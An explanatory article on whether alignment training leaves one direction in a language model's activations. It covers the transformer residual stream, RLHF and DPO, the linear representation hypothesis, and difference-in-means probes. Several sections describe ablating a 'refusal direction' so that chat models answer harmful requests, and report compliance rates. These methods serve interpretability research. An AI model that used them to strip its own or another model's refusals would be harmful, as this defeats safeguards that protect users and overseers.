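# Does alignment training leave a single direction in a language model's activations, and how could one find it?

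## What does it mean to say that alignment is a direction?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Pretraining on a huge number of documents makes it good at this and not much else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which a base model, one that has only been pretrained, receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplies the right name, then continues with unrelated text about the governor of Florida and a convention on plant varieties. Developers therefore train the model further, so that it follows instructions, tells the truth and declines to help with harm. This stage is called alignment training, and it produces the chat models that most people use.

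Interpretability researchers study what happens inside language models, and they want to know what alignment training changes there. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that one direction in the activations of each of 13 open chat models controls whether the model refuses. Some researchers go further and describe all of preference training as a push along one direction. Testing that claim requires definitions of both "direction" and "alignment".

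### One token's path through a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of near-identical layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the request "How do I pick a lock?", for example, "lock" is a token. The model looks up this token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a list of numbers learned in pretraining, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one.

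That list is the first value of the token's residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing of its own. Each layer makes two additions. Its attention heads copy information from earlier tokens' streams into this one, so the stream for "lock" can come to hold the fact that somebody wants to pick it. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one token at a time) then computes something from the updated stream and adds the result. For the token at position $i$ and layer $l$, Arditi and colleagues write:

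$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final sum by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called an activation or, in many papers, a "hidden state".

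Layers only add to the stream, so what one layer writes stays there until a later layer writes its negative. They also read and write through matrices, so no individual entry in the list is special. If you rotated the stream and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. (Elhage and colleagues set aside layer normalisation, a rescaling step, to simplify this account.) There is therefore little reason to expect that entry 17, for example, means "harmful". If anything in the stream does, it is more likely some combination of entries, and the simplest combination to look for is a direction.

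### Supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example conversations with good replies and train the base model to predict those replies token by token. The examples teach the model the format of a dialogue and, if some of the replies are refusals, to refuse harmful requests. Lambert treats this stage as the foundation of instruction-following that the other methods build on.

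Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons between replies rather than example answers. The fine-tuned model produces two replies to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. Researchers usually assume that the chance of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one is higher by 2, that reply has about an 88% chance. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce replies that score higher, with a penalty for moving its output probabilities away from their starting values.

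Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known form of the best solution to the RLHF objective and turned it around. The reward of a reply then becomes a multiple of the log of a ratio, the reply's probability under the trained model over its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one compares two replies to the same prompt, and the following loss remains:

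$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred reply, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is kept close to the starting model. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Some arguments for a single direction start from the gradient of this loss.

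Papers on directions are imprecise about which of these methods a model was trained with, and they often use "RLHF-aligned" to mean just "chat model". Of the 13 models in the refusal study, Arditi and colleagues list six (the Qwen and Yi chat models) as aligned by fine-tuning and seven (Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) as aligned by preference optimisation. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), DPO has become a standard alternative to RLHF for open-weight models, which are the ones whose activations outsiders can read. Lambert adds a further stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and describes RLHF as only one part of the whole process. Researchers therefore need to check how a chat model was trained before treating a direction found in it as evidence about RLHF.

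### Arrows on graph paper

If an activation had only two entries, (3, 4), we could draw it as an arrow from the origin to a point three squares east and four north, with a length of 5. A direction is an arrow of length 1. The activation's projection on a direction is a number that measures how far the activation extends that way. We compute it by multiplying the matching entries of the two arrows and adding the products. The projection is 3 on due east, (1, 0). It is 5, the activation's full length, on (0.6, 0.8), which points the same way as the activation, and 0 on (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to it. We can erase the eastward component by subtracting (3, 0), which leaves (0, 4) and doesn't change the northward component.

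Cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows and ignores their lengths. The arrows (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, so their cosine is 1. The cosine of (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 0.96, that of perpendicular arrows is 0, and that of opposite arrows is −1. In a residual stream with 4,096 entries, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically between −0.02 and 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far larger than chance would produce in a model, although it would be unremarkable for two arrows drawn on paper.

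A subspace is everything that can be reached by scaling and adding a set of arrows, and its rank is the smallest number of arrows needed to reach all of it. Combining (1, 0) and (5, 0) gives only points on the east–west line, so the rank is 1. Combining (1, 0) and (1, 1) gives every point on the sheet, so the rank is 2, and it stays 2 if a third arrow is drawn on the same sheet.

### The linear representation hypothesis

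The idea that such arrows carry meaning is older than chat models. In early word embeddings, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so one arrow seemed to represent gender. The linear representation hypothesis is the more general claim that networks represent high-level concepts as directions. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that people used the phrase in three senses. The first is that the difference between the two words in every such pair lies along the same line. The second is that a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, can detect the concept. The third is that adding a suitable vector, called a steering vector, changes the concept without changing others.

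Park and colleagues proved that the three senses can be unified, given the right way of measuring angles, and tested the result on Llama-2 7B with 27 concepts. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words pointed in much more similar directions than the differences between random pairs. The exception was pairs of a thing and its part. When they added increasing amounts of the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" dropped out of the top five.

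Their proofs cover only the model's last step, where the final activation is multiplied by the unembedding matrix. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) points out that experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where no comparable theory exists, a mismatch that nobody has explained.

Angles between directions are also hard to interpret, because stretching the space changes them. If the plane is stretched threefold from east to west, the perpendicular arrows (1, 1) and (1, −1) become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. Park and colleagues showed that one can stretch the unembedding vectors in this way, shrink the final activations to compensate, and leave every output probability unchanged. A training loss computed from those probabilities is therefore the same for both sets of angles, and a cosine at that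 layer depends partly on how the analyst chooses to scale the space.

The same stretch changes probes and steering vectors differently, though researchers often treat the two as the same kind of thing. A steering vector of (1, 1) becomes (3, 1) on the stretched sheet, while a probe that adds the two entries with weights (1, 1) needs weights of (1/3, 1) to give the same readings. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) base their critique on this difference in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. They also observe that when Arditi and colleagues add a vector to activations, its length matters, but when they remove the same vector, only its direction matters.

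The hypothesis is false if it is meant to cover every concept. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which needs a two-dimensional subspace, and showed that two models use the circle to do arithmetic with weekdays. A version that covers only some concepts is very hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of them. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim has to name its model, layer, property and data to be falsifiable. Their advice applies to a growing literature, since they counted 447 new papers using the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023.

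### Four claims that sound alike

Applied to alignment, "it's a direction" can mean any of the following.

1. A property can be read along a direction. For a given model, layer and set of prompts, the projections tell the cases apart. The claim fails if the best linear probe does badly on fresh prompts. A lot hangs on how one defines the property: Lee and colleagues recount the case of a small model of the board game Othello, in which linear probes told black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy but "mine" from "yours" with 99%.

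2. A direction controls one behaviour. Changing the projection changes the behaviour in the predicted way. The claim fails if the behaviour survives the removal of the direction, or if a control direction, such as a random vector of equal length, does the job just as well. The refusal result is a claim of this kind.

3. Training changed the activations mainly along one direction. This is about a pair of models. Run the same prompts through the model before and after training and subtract. If the differences are close to multiples of one arrow, the claim holds. If it takes many independent arrows to account for most of their size, it fails, and "most" needs a figure that the experimenter fixes beforehand.

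4. Alignment in general is one quantity. A single number would then track honesty, harmlessness and whatever else the training was for, and moving that number would move them all. One trait that shifts while another stays put is enough to refute this.

A direction that carries information about a quantity may not be the right one for steering it. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the arcs between days on the weekday circle encode the time of day, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B. Early hours shift the activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, but by at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. When they pushed activations along the circle, the hour that the model predicted hardly changed. A push of equal length along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

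The fourth claim requires much more than the first three, as a two-dimensional example shows. Suppose a model refuses when an activation's first coordinate exceeds 2 and tells the truth when its second coordinate exceeds 2. Training then adds (3, 0) to every activation. Refusal can be read along the first axis and controlled by moving activations along it, and the whole effect of training has rank 1, but the model tells the truth exactly as often as before.

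Real training could also produce a rank-1 change just by teaching the model a style. Lambert describes preference fine-tuning as largely a matter of style. A model that has learned to open every reply in the same cheerful tone might show a large common shift in its activations, and that shift need not have anything to do with honesty or harm. Good evidence that a direction controls a behaviour can also count against the fourth claim. The male-to-female vector impressed Park and colleagues partly because it didn't affect capitalisation. It raised the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "King" over "king". Similarly, the more narrowly a direction controls refusal, the worse a candidate it is for alignment as a whole.

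Measurements on actual models support this. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with supervised fine-tuned versions and finished chat models, chiefly in the Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B families. For each model, it computed a truthfulness direction and a refusal direction, both by subtracting the mean activation on one set of prompts from the mean on a contrasting set. The truthfulness direction was much the same before and after training, while the refusal direction was different. The two therefore cannot be the same direction in both the base model and the chat model. Training may still have changed honesty, since activations can move along a direction that stays the same.

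## How is a candidate direction found?

Most published refusal and truthfulness directions come from a method called difference-in-means. A researcher runs a model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, averages the activations over each set, and subtracts one average from the other to get the direction. This requires no training and little computing, but the researcher has to choose the prompts, token and layer. Other methods can produce a different direction from the same activations.

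### Two averages and a subtraction

Arditi and colleagues began with 128 harmful instructions, such as a request for a virus that destroys data, and 128 harmless ones, such as a request for two benefits of going to college. They ran each chat model on all of them and recorded the residual stream. For each layer $l$ and token position $i$, they averaged the activations over the harmful prompts to get $\mu_i^{(l)}$ and over the harmless prompts to get $\nu_i^{(l)}$. The candidate vector is the difference:

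$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}$$

Suppose activations had only three entries, and at some layer and position the harmful prompts average (3, 1, 2) and the harmless ones average (1, 1, 1). The difference vector is (2, 0, 1). Its second entry is zero because the average is the same in both sets, however much that entry varies from prompt to prompt.

Any average difference between the harmful and harmless prompts stays in the vector. If the harmful prompts were longer, part of the vector would represent length. To limit this, Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, matched each harmful request with a harmless one similar in topic and wording, such as a request about hacking into a government database with one about securing such a database.

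The choice of token matters too. Software wraps every instruction to a chat model in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Arditi and colleagues used only the template tokens that follow the instruction. The activation at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it, so in "How do I kill a frozen program?", the activation at "kill" cannot reflect "a frozen program". The template tokens come after the whole request, and the model computes the first word of its reply at the last one. They are also the same in every prompt, so whatever the model represents about the token itself cancels in the subtraction.

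In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied the Llama-2 models' activations on true and false statements. Activations taken from the last word of each statement sometimes varied mainly with the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true. Marks and Tegmark therefore used activations from the punctuation mark after the statement. A separate test supported this choice. They ran a model on a false statement, replaced one activation at a time with the matching activation from a true statement, and measured how far the model's output moved towards "TRUE". Replacements at the end of the statement were among the few that moved it a lot.

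### Choosing among 160 candidates

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, which makes 160 candidate vectors. Arditi and colleagues tested each one on 32 further harmful prompts and 32 further harmless ones. Generating full replies would have been slow, so they used the probability $P$ that the first token is "I". This is a good estimate of the probability of refusal because Llama-3 usually starts a refusal with "I cannot". They scored each prompt with the log-odds, $\log\frac{P}{1-P}$, which is positive when refusal is more likely than not.

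For each candidate vector, they computed the average score on harmful prompts with the vector removed and on harmless prompts with it added. They also used the KL divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes, to measure how much removing the vector changed the model's output probabilities on harmless prompts. They then picked the vector whose removal lowered refusal the most, provided that adding it pushed the harmless score above 0, the KL divergence stayed below 0.1, and the layer was in the first 80% of the network. Removing a direction near the end of the network might only stop the model from writing the word "I", which would reveal little about how it decides to refuse.

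The selected vector came from the last template token in nine of the 13 models. In three others, Yi 6B and the two Llama-3 models, it came from the marker that ends the user's turn. Its depth ranged from layer 21 of 80 in Llama-2 70B to layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B. Some vectors barely passed. In Llama-3 70B, for example, adding the vector to harmless prompts gave an average score of only 0.126, equivalent to a refusal probability of about 53%.

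This procedure selects vectors for their effect on refusal in the validation prompts, so a strong effect on those prompts is not evidence that a vector works more generally. That evidence has to come from new prompts, which Arditi and colleagues later used. They describe their method as a set of heuristics that is probably not optimal, and their paper as a proof that such a direction exists rather than a study of how best to find it.

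### Removing and adding a vector

Finding a vector is only half of the specification. As *COSMIC* (2025) points out, a method must also fix where in the model to apply the vector and by what formula. Arditi and colleagues used two formulas. In activation addition, they added the vector at the layer it came from, for every token:

$$x' = x + r$$

In the example, this takes an average harmless activation, (1, 1, 1), exactly to the harmful average, (3, 1, 2). In directional ablation, they subtracted the activation's component along the unit vector $\hat{r}$, which points the same way as $r$:

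$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$$

If the activation is (4, 2, 1) and the vector is (2, 0, 1), multiplying matching entries and adding gives 9. The squared length of the vector is 5, so the activation's component along the vector is 9/5 = 1.8 times the vector. Subtracting 1.8 × (2, 0, 1) leaves (0.4, 2, −0.8), which is perpendicular to the vector. Arditi and colleagues subtracted this component at every layer and every token, since a later layer could otherwise write it back. The ablation can also be made permanent, with the same outputs, by replacing each matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$, where $\hat{r}$ is the vector scaled to length 1.

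Ablation sets the projection to zero, but harmless prompts don't necessarily have a projection of zero. In the example, the harmless average has a projection of 1.34, the harmful average 3.58, and the activation (4, 2, 1) started at 4.02, so ablation pushes it past the harmless value. To give it the harmless value, we add back the harmless average's component along the direction, (1.2, 0, 0.6), which produces (1.6, 2, −0.2).

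Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, turned this correction into a general formula. (An affine function is a linear one plus a constant.) With $\nu$ for the harmless average and $\mathrm{proj}_r$ for the component along $r$, the formula is:

$$x' = x - \mathrm{proj}_r(x) + \mathrm{proj}_r(\nu) + \alpha r$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives every activation the harmless projection, and setting it to 1 gives every activation the harmful one. With plain addition, the resulting projection depends on the starting activation. For example, adding (2, 0, 1) to (4, 2, 1) gives a projection of 6.26, far beyond the harmful average.

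Marshall and colleagues tested the formula on ten models. Llama-3 8B answered both a request for career advice and a request for a botnet when $\alpha$ was 0, and refused both when it was 1. The control was imperfect, and values of about −0.5 and 1.5 worked better than 0 and 1. In a version of RWKV, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain ablation reduced the answers to strings of digits and word fragments, while the corrected formula gave fluent text. They inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama-2. If a model gives nonsense after ablation, the cause may therefore be the choice of zero rather than the choice of direction.

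### Other ways to compute the direction

The table lists four other common estimators. Here $x_i$ is an activation, $s_i$ is +1 or −1 depending on which set $x_i$ belongs to, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the DPO loss.

| Method | Direction | Departs from the mean difference when |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | the $w$ that minimises $-\sum_i \log \sigma(s_i(w \cdot x_i + b))$ | unrelated features vary along directions that are not perpendicular to the one sought |
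| Linear discriminant analysis | $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu - \nu)$, with $\Sigma$ the covariance within each set | some entries vary more than others, or vary together |
| Principal component of paired differences | the unit vector $w$ that maximises $w^\top C w$, with $C$ the covariance of the differences | the differences vary most along a line other than their average |
| Gradient descent on behaviour | the unit vector $r$ that minimises a loss on the model's replies while $r$ is removed or added | later layers respond more strongly to some other direction |

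Linear discriminant analysis can give a different direction from the mean difference. Suppose the mean difference is (1, 1), and within each set the two entries vary independently, the first with a variance of 1 and the second with a variance of 9. The method divides each entry of the mean difference by its variance, which gives (1, 1/9). The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.78, an angle of about 39 degrees. The discriminant direction classifies better. If the activations follow a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the averages sorts 70% of them correctly along (1, 1/9) and 62% along (1, 1). It is worse as a steering vector, at least for moving one average onto the other, because adding it moves the second entry only a ninth of the way. The two directions are the same when all entries have the same variance and are uncorrelated.

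Logistic regression is a common way to train a linear probe. Marks and Tegmark proved that with unlimited data, and the same covariance in both sets, it finds the discriminant direction. They also explained why an accurate probe can point in a different direction from truth. Suppose that truth adds (1, 0) to an activation, while an unrelated feature such as the topic adds a varying multiple of (1, 1). Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the topic, so the best probe has the weights (1, −1) and separates true from false perfectly. But (1, −1) is twice the truth vector minus the topic vector, so adding it to an activation would change the topic as well. The mean difference is (1, 0), the truth vector itself, if topics are balanced between the two sets.

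When each activation has 4,096 entries, 256 prompts are also far too few to estimate the covariance matrix fully, and the estimate has no inverse. Researchers must add a stabilising term, and the result then depends partly on that term. The mean difference avoids this problem because it needs only the two averages.

Principal component analysis finds the line along which a set of points varies most. A researcher pairs each positive example with a negative one and applies the method to the differences. Suppose half of the differences are (3, 1) and half are (3, −1). Their average, (3, 0), is the vector we want. Standard principal component analysis subtracts this average first, which leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so it returns (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the vector we want. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) raises the extreme form of this objection.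 If every difference were the same vector, nothing would vary and the method would have no answer.

The objection depends on that subtraction. *How well do truth probes generalise?* describes a version that subtracts the average of each question's answers from those answers, then pools the results. Each pair then contributes plus and minus half of its difference, and the top component in the example becomes (1, 0), which is correct. This version fails when the part that varies between the differences is larger than the part they share. If the differences were (1, 3) and (1, −3), it would also return (0, 1).

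Gradient descent on behaviour skips the averages. It repeatedly adjusts a direction so that removing it makes the model comply, or adding it makes the model refuse. Winninger compared one such method with the mean difference on Qwen models, removing a single direction each time and counting how often the model then gave a harmful answer to a harmful request. The scores were 67% for the optimised direction and 65% for the mean difference in Qwen 2.5 7B, and 52% and 51% in Qwen 3 4B. In Qwen 3 8B, they were 23% and 7%. Optimisation therefore gained almost nothing where the mean difference worked, and where it failed, the optimised direction left most refusals intact too. (Removing several directions at once did better there.)

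The optimised direction took hours to find on a laptop graphics card. Winninger's own method fits a flexible classifier to the activations and takes the direction along which the classifier's output changes fastest. This took seconds and scored 20% on Qwen 3 8B. Removing up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in the 8B and 14B models. In the smallest model, Qwen 3 1.7B, removing random directions raised harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so the 80% achieved with the mean difference in that model may partly reflect damage that almost any edit would cause.

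### The case for the mean difference

Marks and Tegmark compared the methods by computing directions from true and false statements about cities, then adding them to the model's activations for false statements about Spanish words. A score of 0 meant no effect, and 1 meant that the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it did true ones. In Llama-2 13B, the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the mean difference 0.77, although the two were about equally accurate as classifiers. Across training sets and models, the mean difference did best in seven of eight conditions. Its lead was much smaller in the 70B model, where logistic regression scored 0.55 and the mean difference 0.58 in the same comparison.

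A vector can change whether a model labels statements true without representing truth. In the same experiment, Marks and Tegmark computed a vector from likely and unlikely continuations of nonfactual text, a distinction unrelated to truth. In the 13B model it scored 0.70, close to the vector from the city statements. Truth and probability were strongly correlated (0.95) among the Spanish statements, which may explain the effect.

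Soon afterwards, Nora Belrose gave a theoretical argument in EleutherAI's 2023 note *diff in means*. It concerns a researcher who wants to shift a concept that a model uses but has only imperfect labels for it. Belrose assumed that the model computes the concept as a weighted sum of the activation's entries, with unknown weights $\beta$, plus a constant, and that this sum predicts the labels at least slightly better than a constant guess would. She proved that $\beta$ must then have a positive dot product with the mean difference $\delta$ ($\beta \cdot \delta > 0$). Otherwise the sum would on average be no higher for positive examples than for negative ones, and a constant would predict the labels at least as well. Conversely, any weights with a positive dot product with $\delta$ can be rescaled to predict the labels better than a constant guess.

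Adding $\delta$ therefore always moves the model's concept in the intended direction, and no other direction has this guarantee. In the earlier example, the mean difference was (1, 1) and the discriminant direction was (1, 1/9). If the model's weights are (−1, 2), they satisfy the assumption, because their dot product with (1, 1) is 1. But their dot product with (1, 1/9) is about −0.78, so adding the discriminant direction would move the concept the wrong way.

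The "worst-case optimal" guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, and the size can be arbitrarily small. It also assumes that the model has a linear concept related to the labels, which a researcher looking for a refusal direction would like to establish. Finally, it applies to someone who knows nothing else about $\beta$. If the weights were known, the best vector to add would be $\beta$ itself, which is an argument for methods that use gradients to learn how later layers respond.

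Im and Li offer another proof, for paired examples. Adding a single vector $v$ to each negative activation $h_-$ approximates its positive partner $h_+$ with the smallest average squared error, $\mathbb{E}\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2$, when $v$ is the average difference between partners, because an average minimises squared error. The theorem shows what difference-in-means optimises, but it doesn't show that a model's behaviour follows the same measure.

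Their experiments are more informative. They steered a Llama 7B chat model towards seven behaviours, including refusal, wealth-seeking and willingness to be corrected, always at layer 13. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference worked best for all seven. For refusal, 90% of answers matched the target with the mean difference, compared with 80% with a classifier's direction and 64% with the principal component of differences. On open-ended questions, where GPT-4 rated the replies, the mean difference worked best for only four behaviours. The classifier's direction worked best for the other three, sometimes by a wide margin. For willingness to be corrected, it changed the rating by 7.58 points, compared with 2.28 for the mean difference.

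Im and Li also found that, on questions where the model already favoured the target answer, adding the mean difference made that answer less likely for every behaviour, by 34 percentage points for refusal. The classifier's vector made it slightly more likely. Length may be part of the reason. The two vectors pointed in similar directions in the case that Im and Li plotted, but the mean difference was much longer, and a long vector can carry an activation well past the positive average. Such comparisons therefore test a vector's direction and length together.

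### What predicts a usable vector

Averaging the differences in activations gives a direction for any two sets of prompts, even if the model doesn't represent the difference between them along a line. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs that such an average would be useful. He used 36 sets of questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. For each question, he appended first the answer that matched the behaviour and then the one that didn't, and took the difference between the activations at the answer token in layer 13 of Llama-2 7B Chat. The steering vector was the average of 250 such differences. On 500 other questions, he measured how much the vector raised the matching answer's score relative to the other answer's, and how often it lowered that relative score.

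The best sign that steering would work was agreement among the individual differences, measured as their average cosine similarity to the steering vector. Where agreement was high, steering had larger effects and backfired on fewer questions. In the least steerable sets, many differences were nearly perpendicular to their average. The steering vector alone does not show how well the differences agree. For example, the average of (3, 1) and (3, −1) points along (1, 0), as does the average of (1, 3) and (1, −3), but the first two differences each have a cosine of 0.95 with their average and the second two only 0.32.

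The separation between the two groups of activations also predicted how well steering worked. Braun projected the activations onto the line through the two groups' averages and divided the gap between the averages by the typical spread around them. Question sets with a larger ratio were easier to steer. For refusal, this measure is more useful than the agreement score, which depends on how the prompts are paired, because harmful and harmless prompts usually don't come in natural pairs. More data does not fix a poor vector. For most question sets, the vectors from 150 and 500 examples had a cosine similarity above 0.95, but a vector can stabilize quickly and still steer badly.

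Braun concluded that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suspect that many failures instead occur because researchers use the same layer and strength for every concept. They computed 500 differences per concept, at every layer, from activations at the last token of the prompt. Steering tended to work at the layers where these differences agreed most, and those layers varied by concept. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest agreement cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best result by 39.8% on average across three model families. Oddly, the vectors that steered best came from activations averaged over the tokens of the reply, rather than from the last token of the prompt.

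Their data also support part of Braun's explanation. For each concept, they applied five pairs of contrasting prompts to the same 100 questions. For some concepts, the five pairs gave similar differences on any one question, but the direction of the difference changed from question to question. Concepts with more of this variation took longer to search (correlation 0.44), and their best results were worse (−0.46). A better search would not remove the second effect. Correlations of this size still leave most of the variation between concepts unexplained.

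A vector that steers a model toward a behaviour may not be the only one that can. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well.

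## Why can a probe find a direction that the model does not use?

A linear probe can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly along a direction that has no effect on whether the model refuses. Sometimes the method returns a direction regardless of what the model does. The two sets of prompts may differ in topic or phrasing as well as in harm, or the activations may have so many entries that the probe fits well by chance. A model can also contain information that none of its later layers use.

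### Two averages always differ by one vector

If a researcher sorts 256 prompts into two groups by tossing a coin for each, the groups' average activations will still differ at least slightly. Difference-in-means will therefore return a direction for the coin toss, although nothing in the model represents the toss. The method always returns exactly one direction because it subtracts one average from the other.

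Removing that direction makes the two averages equal. As before, let $\mu$ and $\nu$ be the averages, $r$ their difference and $\hat{r}$ the unit vector along $r$. After directional ablation, the gap between the averages is:

$$(\mu - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top \mu) - (\nu - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top \nu) = r - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top r = 0$$

In the earlier example, the averages (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1) both become (−0.2, 1, 0.4).

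Belrose and co-authors proved in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear probe can then beat a constant guess. The proof relies on the fact that the usual losses for training probes, including the one that logistic regression minimises, are convex: the average loss over a set of scores is never lower than the loss at the average score. If $m$ is the average that both groups now share, $z$ a prompt's label, $L$ the loss, and $w$ and $b$ the probe's weights and constant, then:

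$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(w \cdot x + b,\, z)\right] \ge \mathbb{E}\left[L(w \cdot m + b,\, z)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every prompt the same score, so no choice of weights improves on a constant score. Conversely, if no linear probe beats a constant score on the logistic-regression loss, the averages must be equal.

Every two-way contrast is therefore "one-dimensional" in the sense that deleting one direction leaves a linear probe with nothing to learn. This is as true of the coin tosses as of harm, so we learn nothing about the model from it. The number of directions rises with the number of labels. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, Belrose and co-authors removed 17 directions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a probe, deletes the directions it uses and repeats. After 20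 rounds it had deleted 360 directions, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag. The number of directions therefore depends on the labels and the erasure method as well as on the model.

The theorem does not cover behaviour. Removing the coin-toss direction would erase the labels just as thoroughly, but it would probably not change how often the model refuses. The drop in refusals that Arditi and colleagues reported is therefore a real finding about their models.

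The guarantee also covers only the prompts, or the distribution of prompts, used to compute the averages. On other prompts, the two groups' averages can differ again. The guarantee is also limited to convex losses. Suppose that after erasure one group always has a projection of 0, while the other has −1 two-thirds of the time and 2 one-third of the time. Both groups average 0, so logistic regression finds nothing, yet a cut-off at −0.5 sorts 83% of cases correctly if the groups are equally large. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes this point about AUROC, a common measure of probes. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. In this example it is 0.67 once the sign of the score is reversed.

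### Prompt sets that differ in more than harm

Public collections of harmful prompts differ from everyday instructions in topic and phrasing as well as in harmfulness, and a probe can learn those differences instead. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven chat models to tell harmful prompts from benign ones. Accuracy was at least 98.8% on held-out prompts from the same datasets but fell sharply on harmful prompts from other datasets. For Llama-3.1 70B, one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 0.5%, meaning it labeled almost every harmful prompt as benign.

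A classifier that uses no activations and only counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original datasets, with most scores above 95%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless requests, the probes flagged at most 17%.

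Wang and colleagues conclude that such probes learn instructional phrasing and trigger words. Their experiments strongly support this for classifiers trained on data in which the benign examples never share the phrasing of the harmful ones. The experiments are weaker evidence about the models, which may well represent harm in a way that the probe missed because phrasing alone was enough to separate the training examples.

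One can check whether a probe relies only on word statistics by using prompts whose words don't give away the label. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used XSTest, which pairs requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?", and always tested on types of prompt that the probe had not seen in training. The best text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.728, and prompt length alone scored 0.508. Probes on four base models scored 0.878 to 0.931, so they detected something that simple word statistics miss.

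On a second set of prompts, written by different people, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier scored 0.64. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sound harmful, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so they were partly responding to how harmful a prompt sounds.

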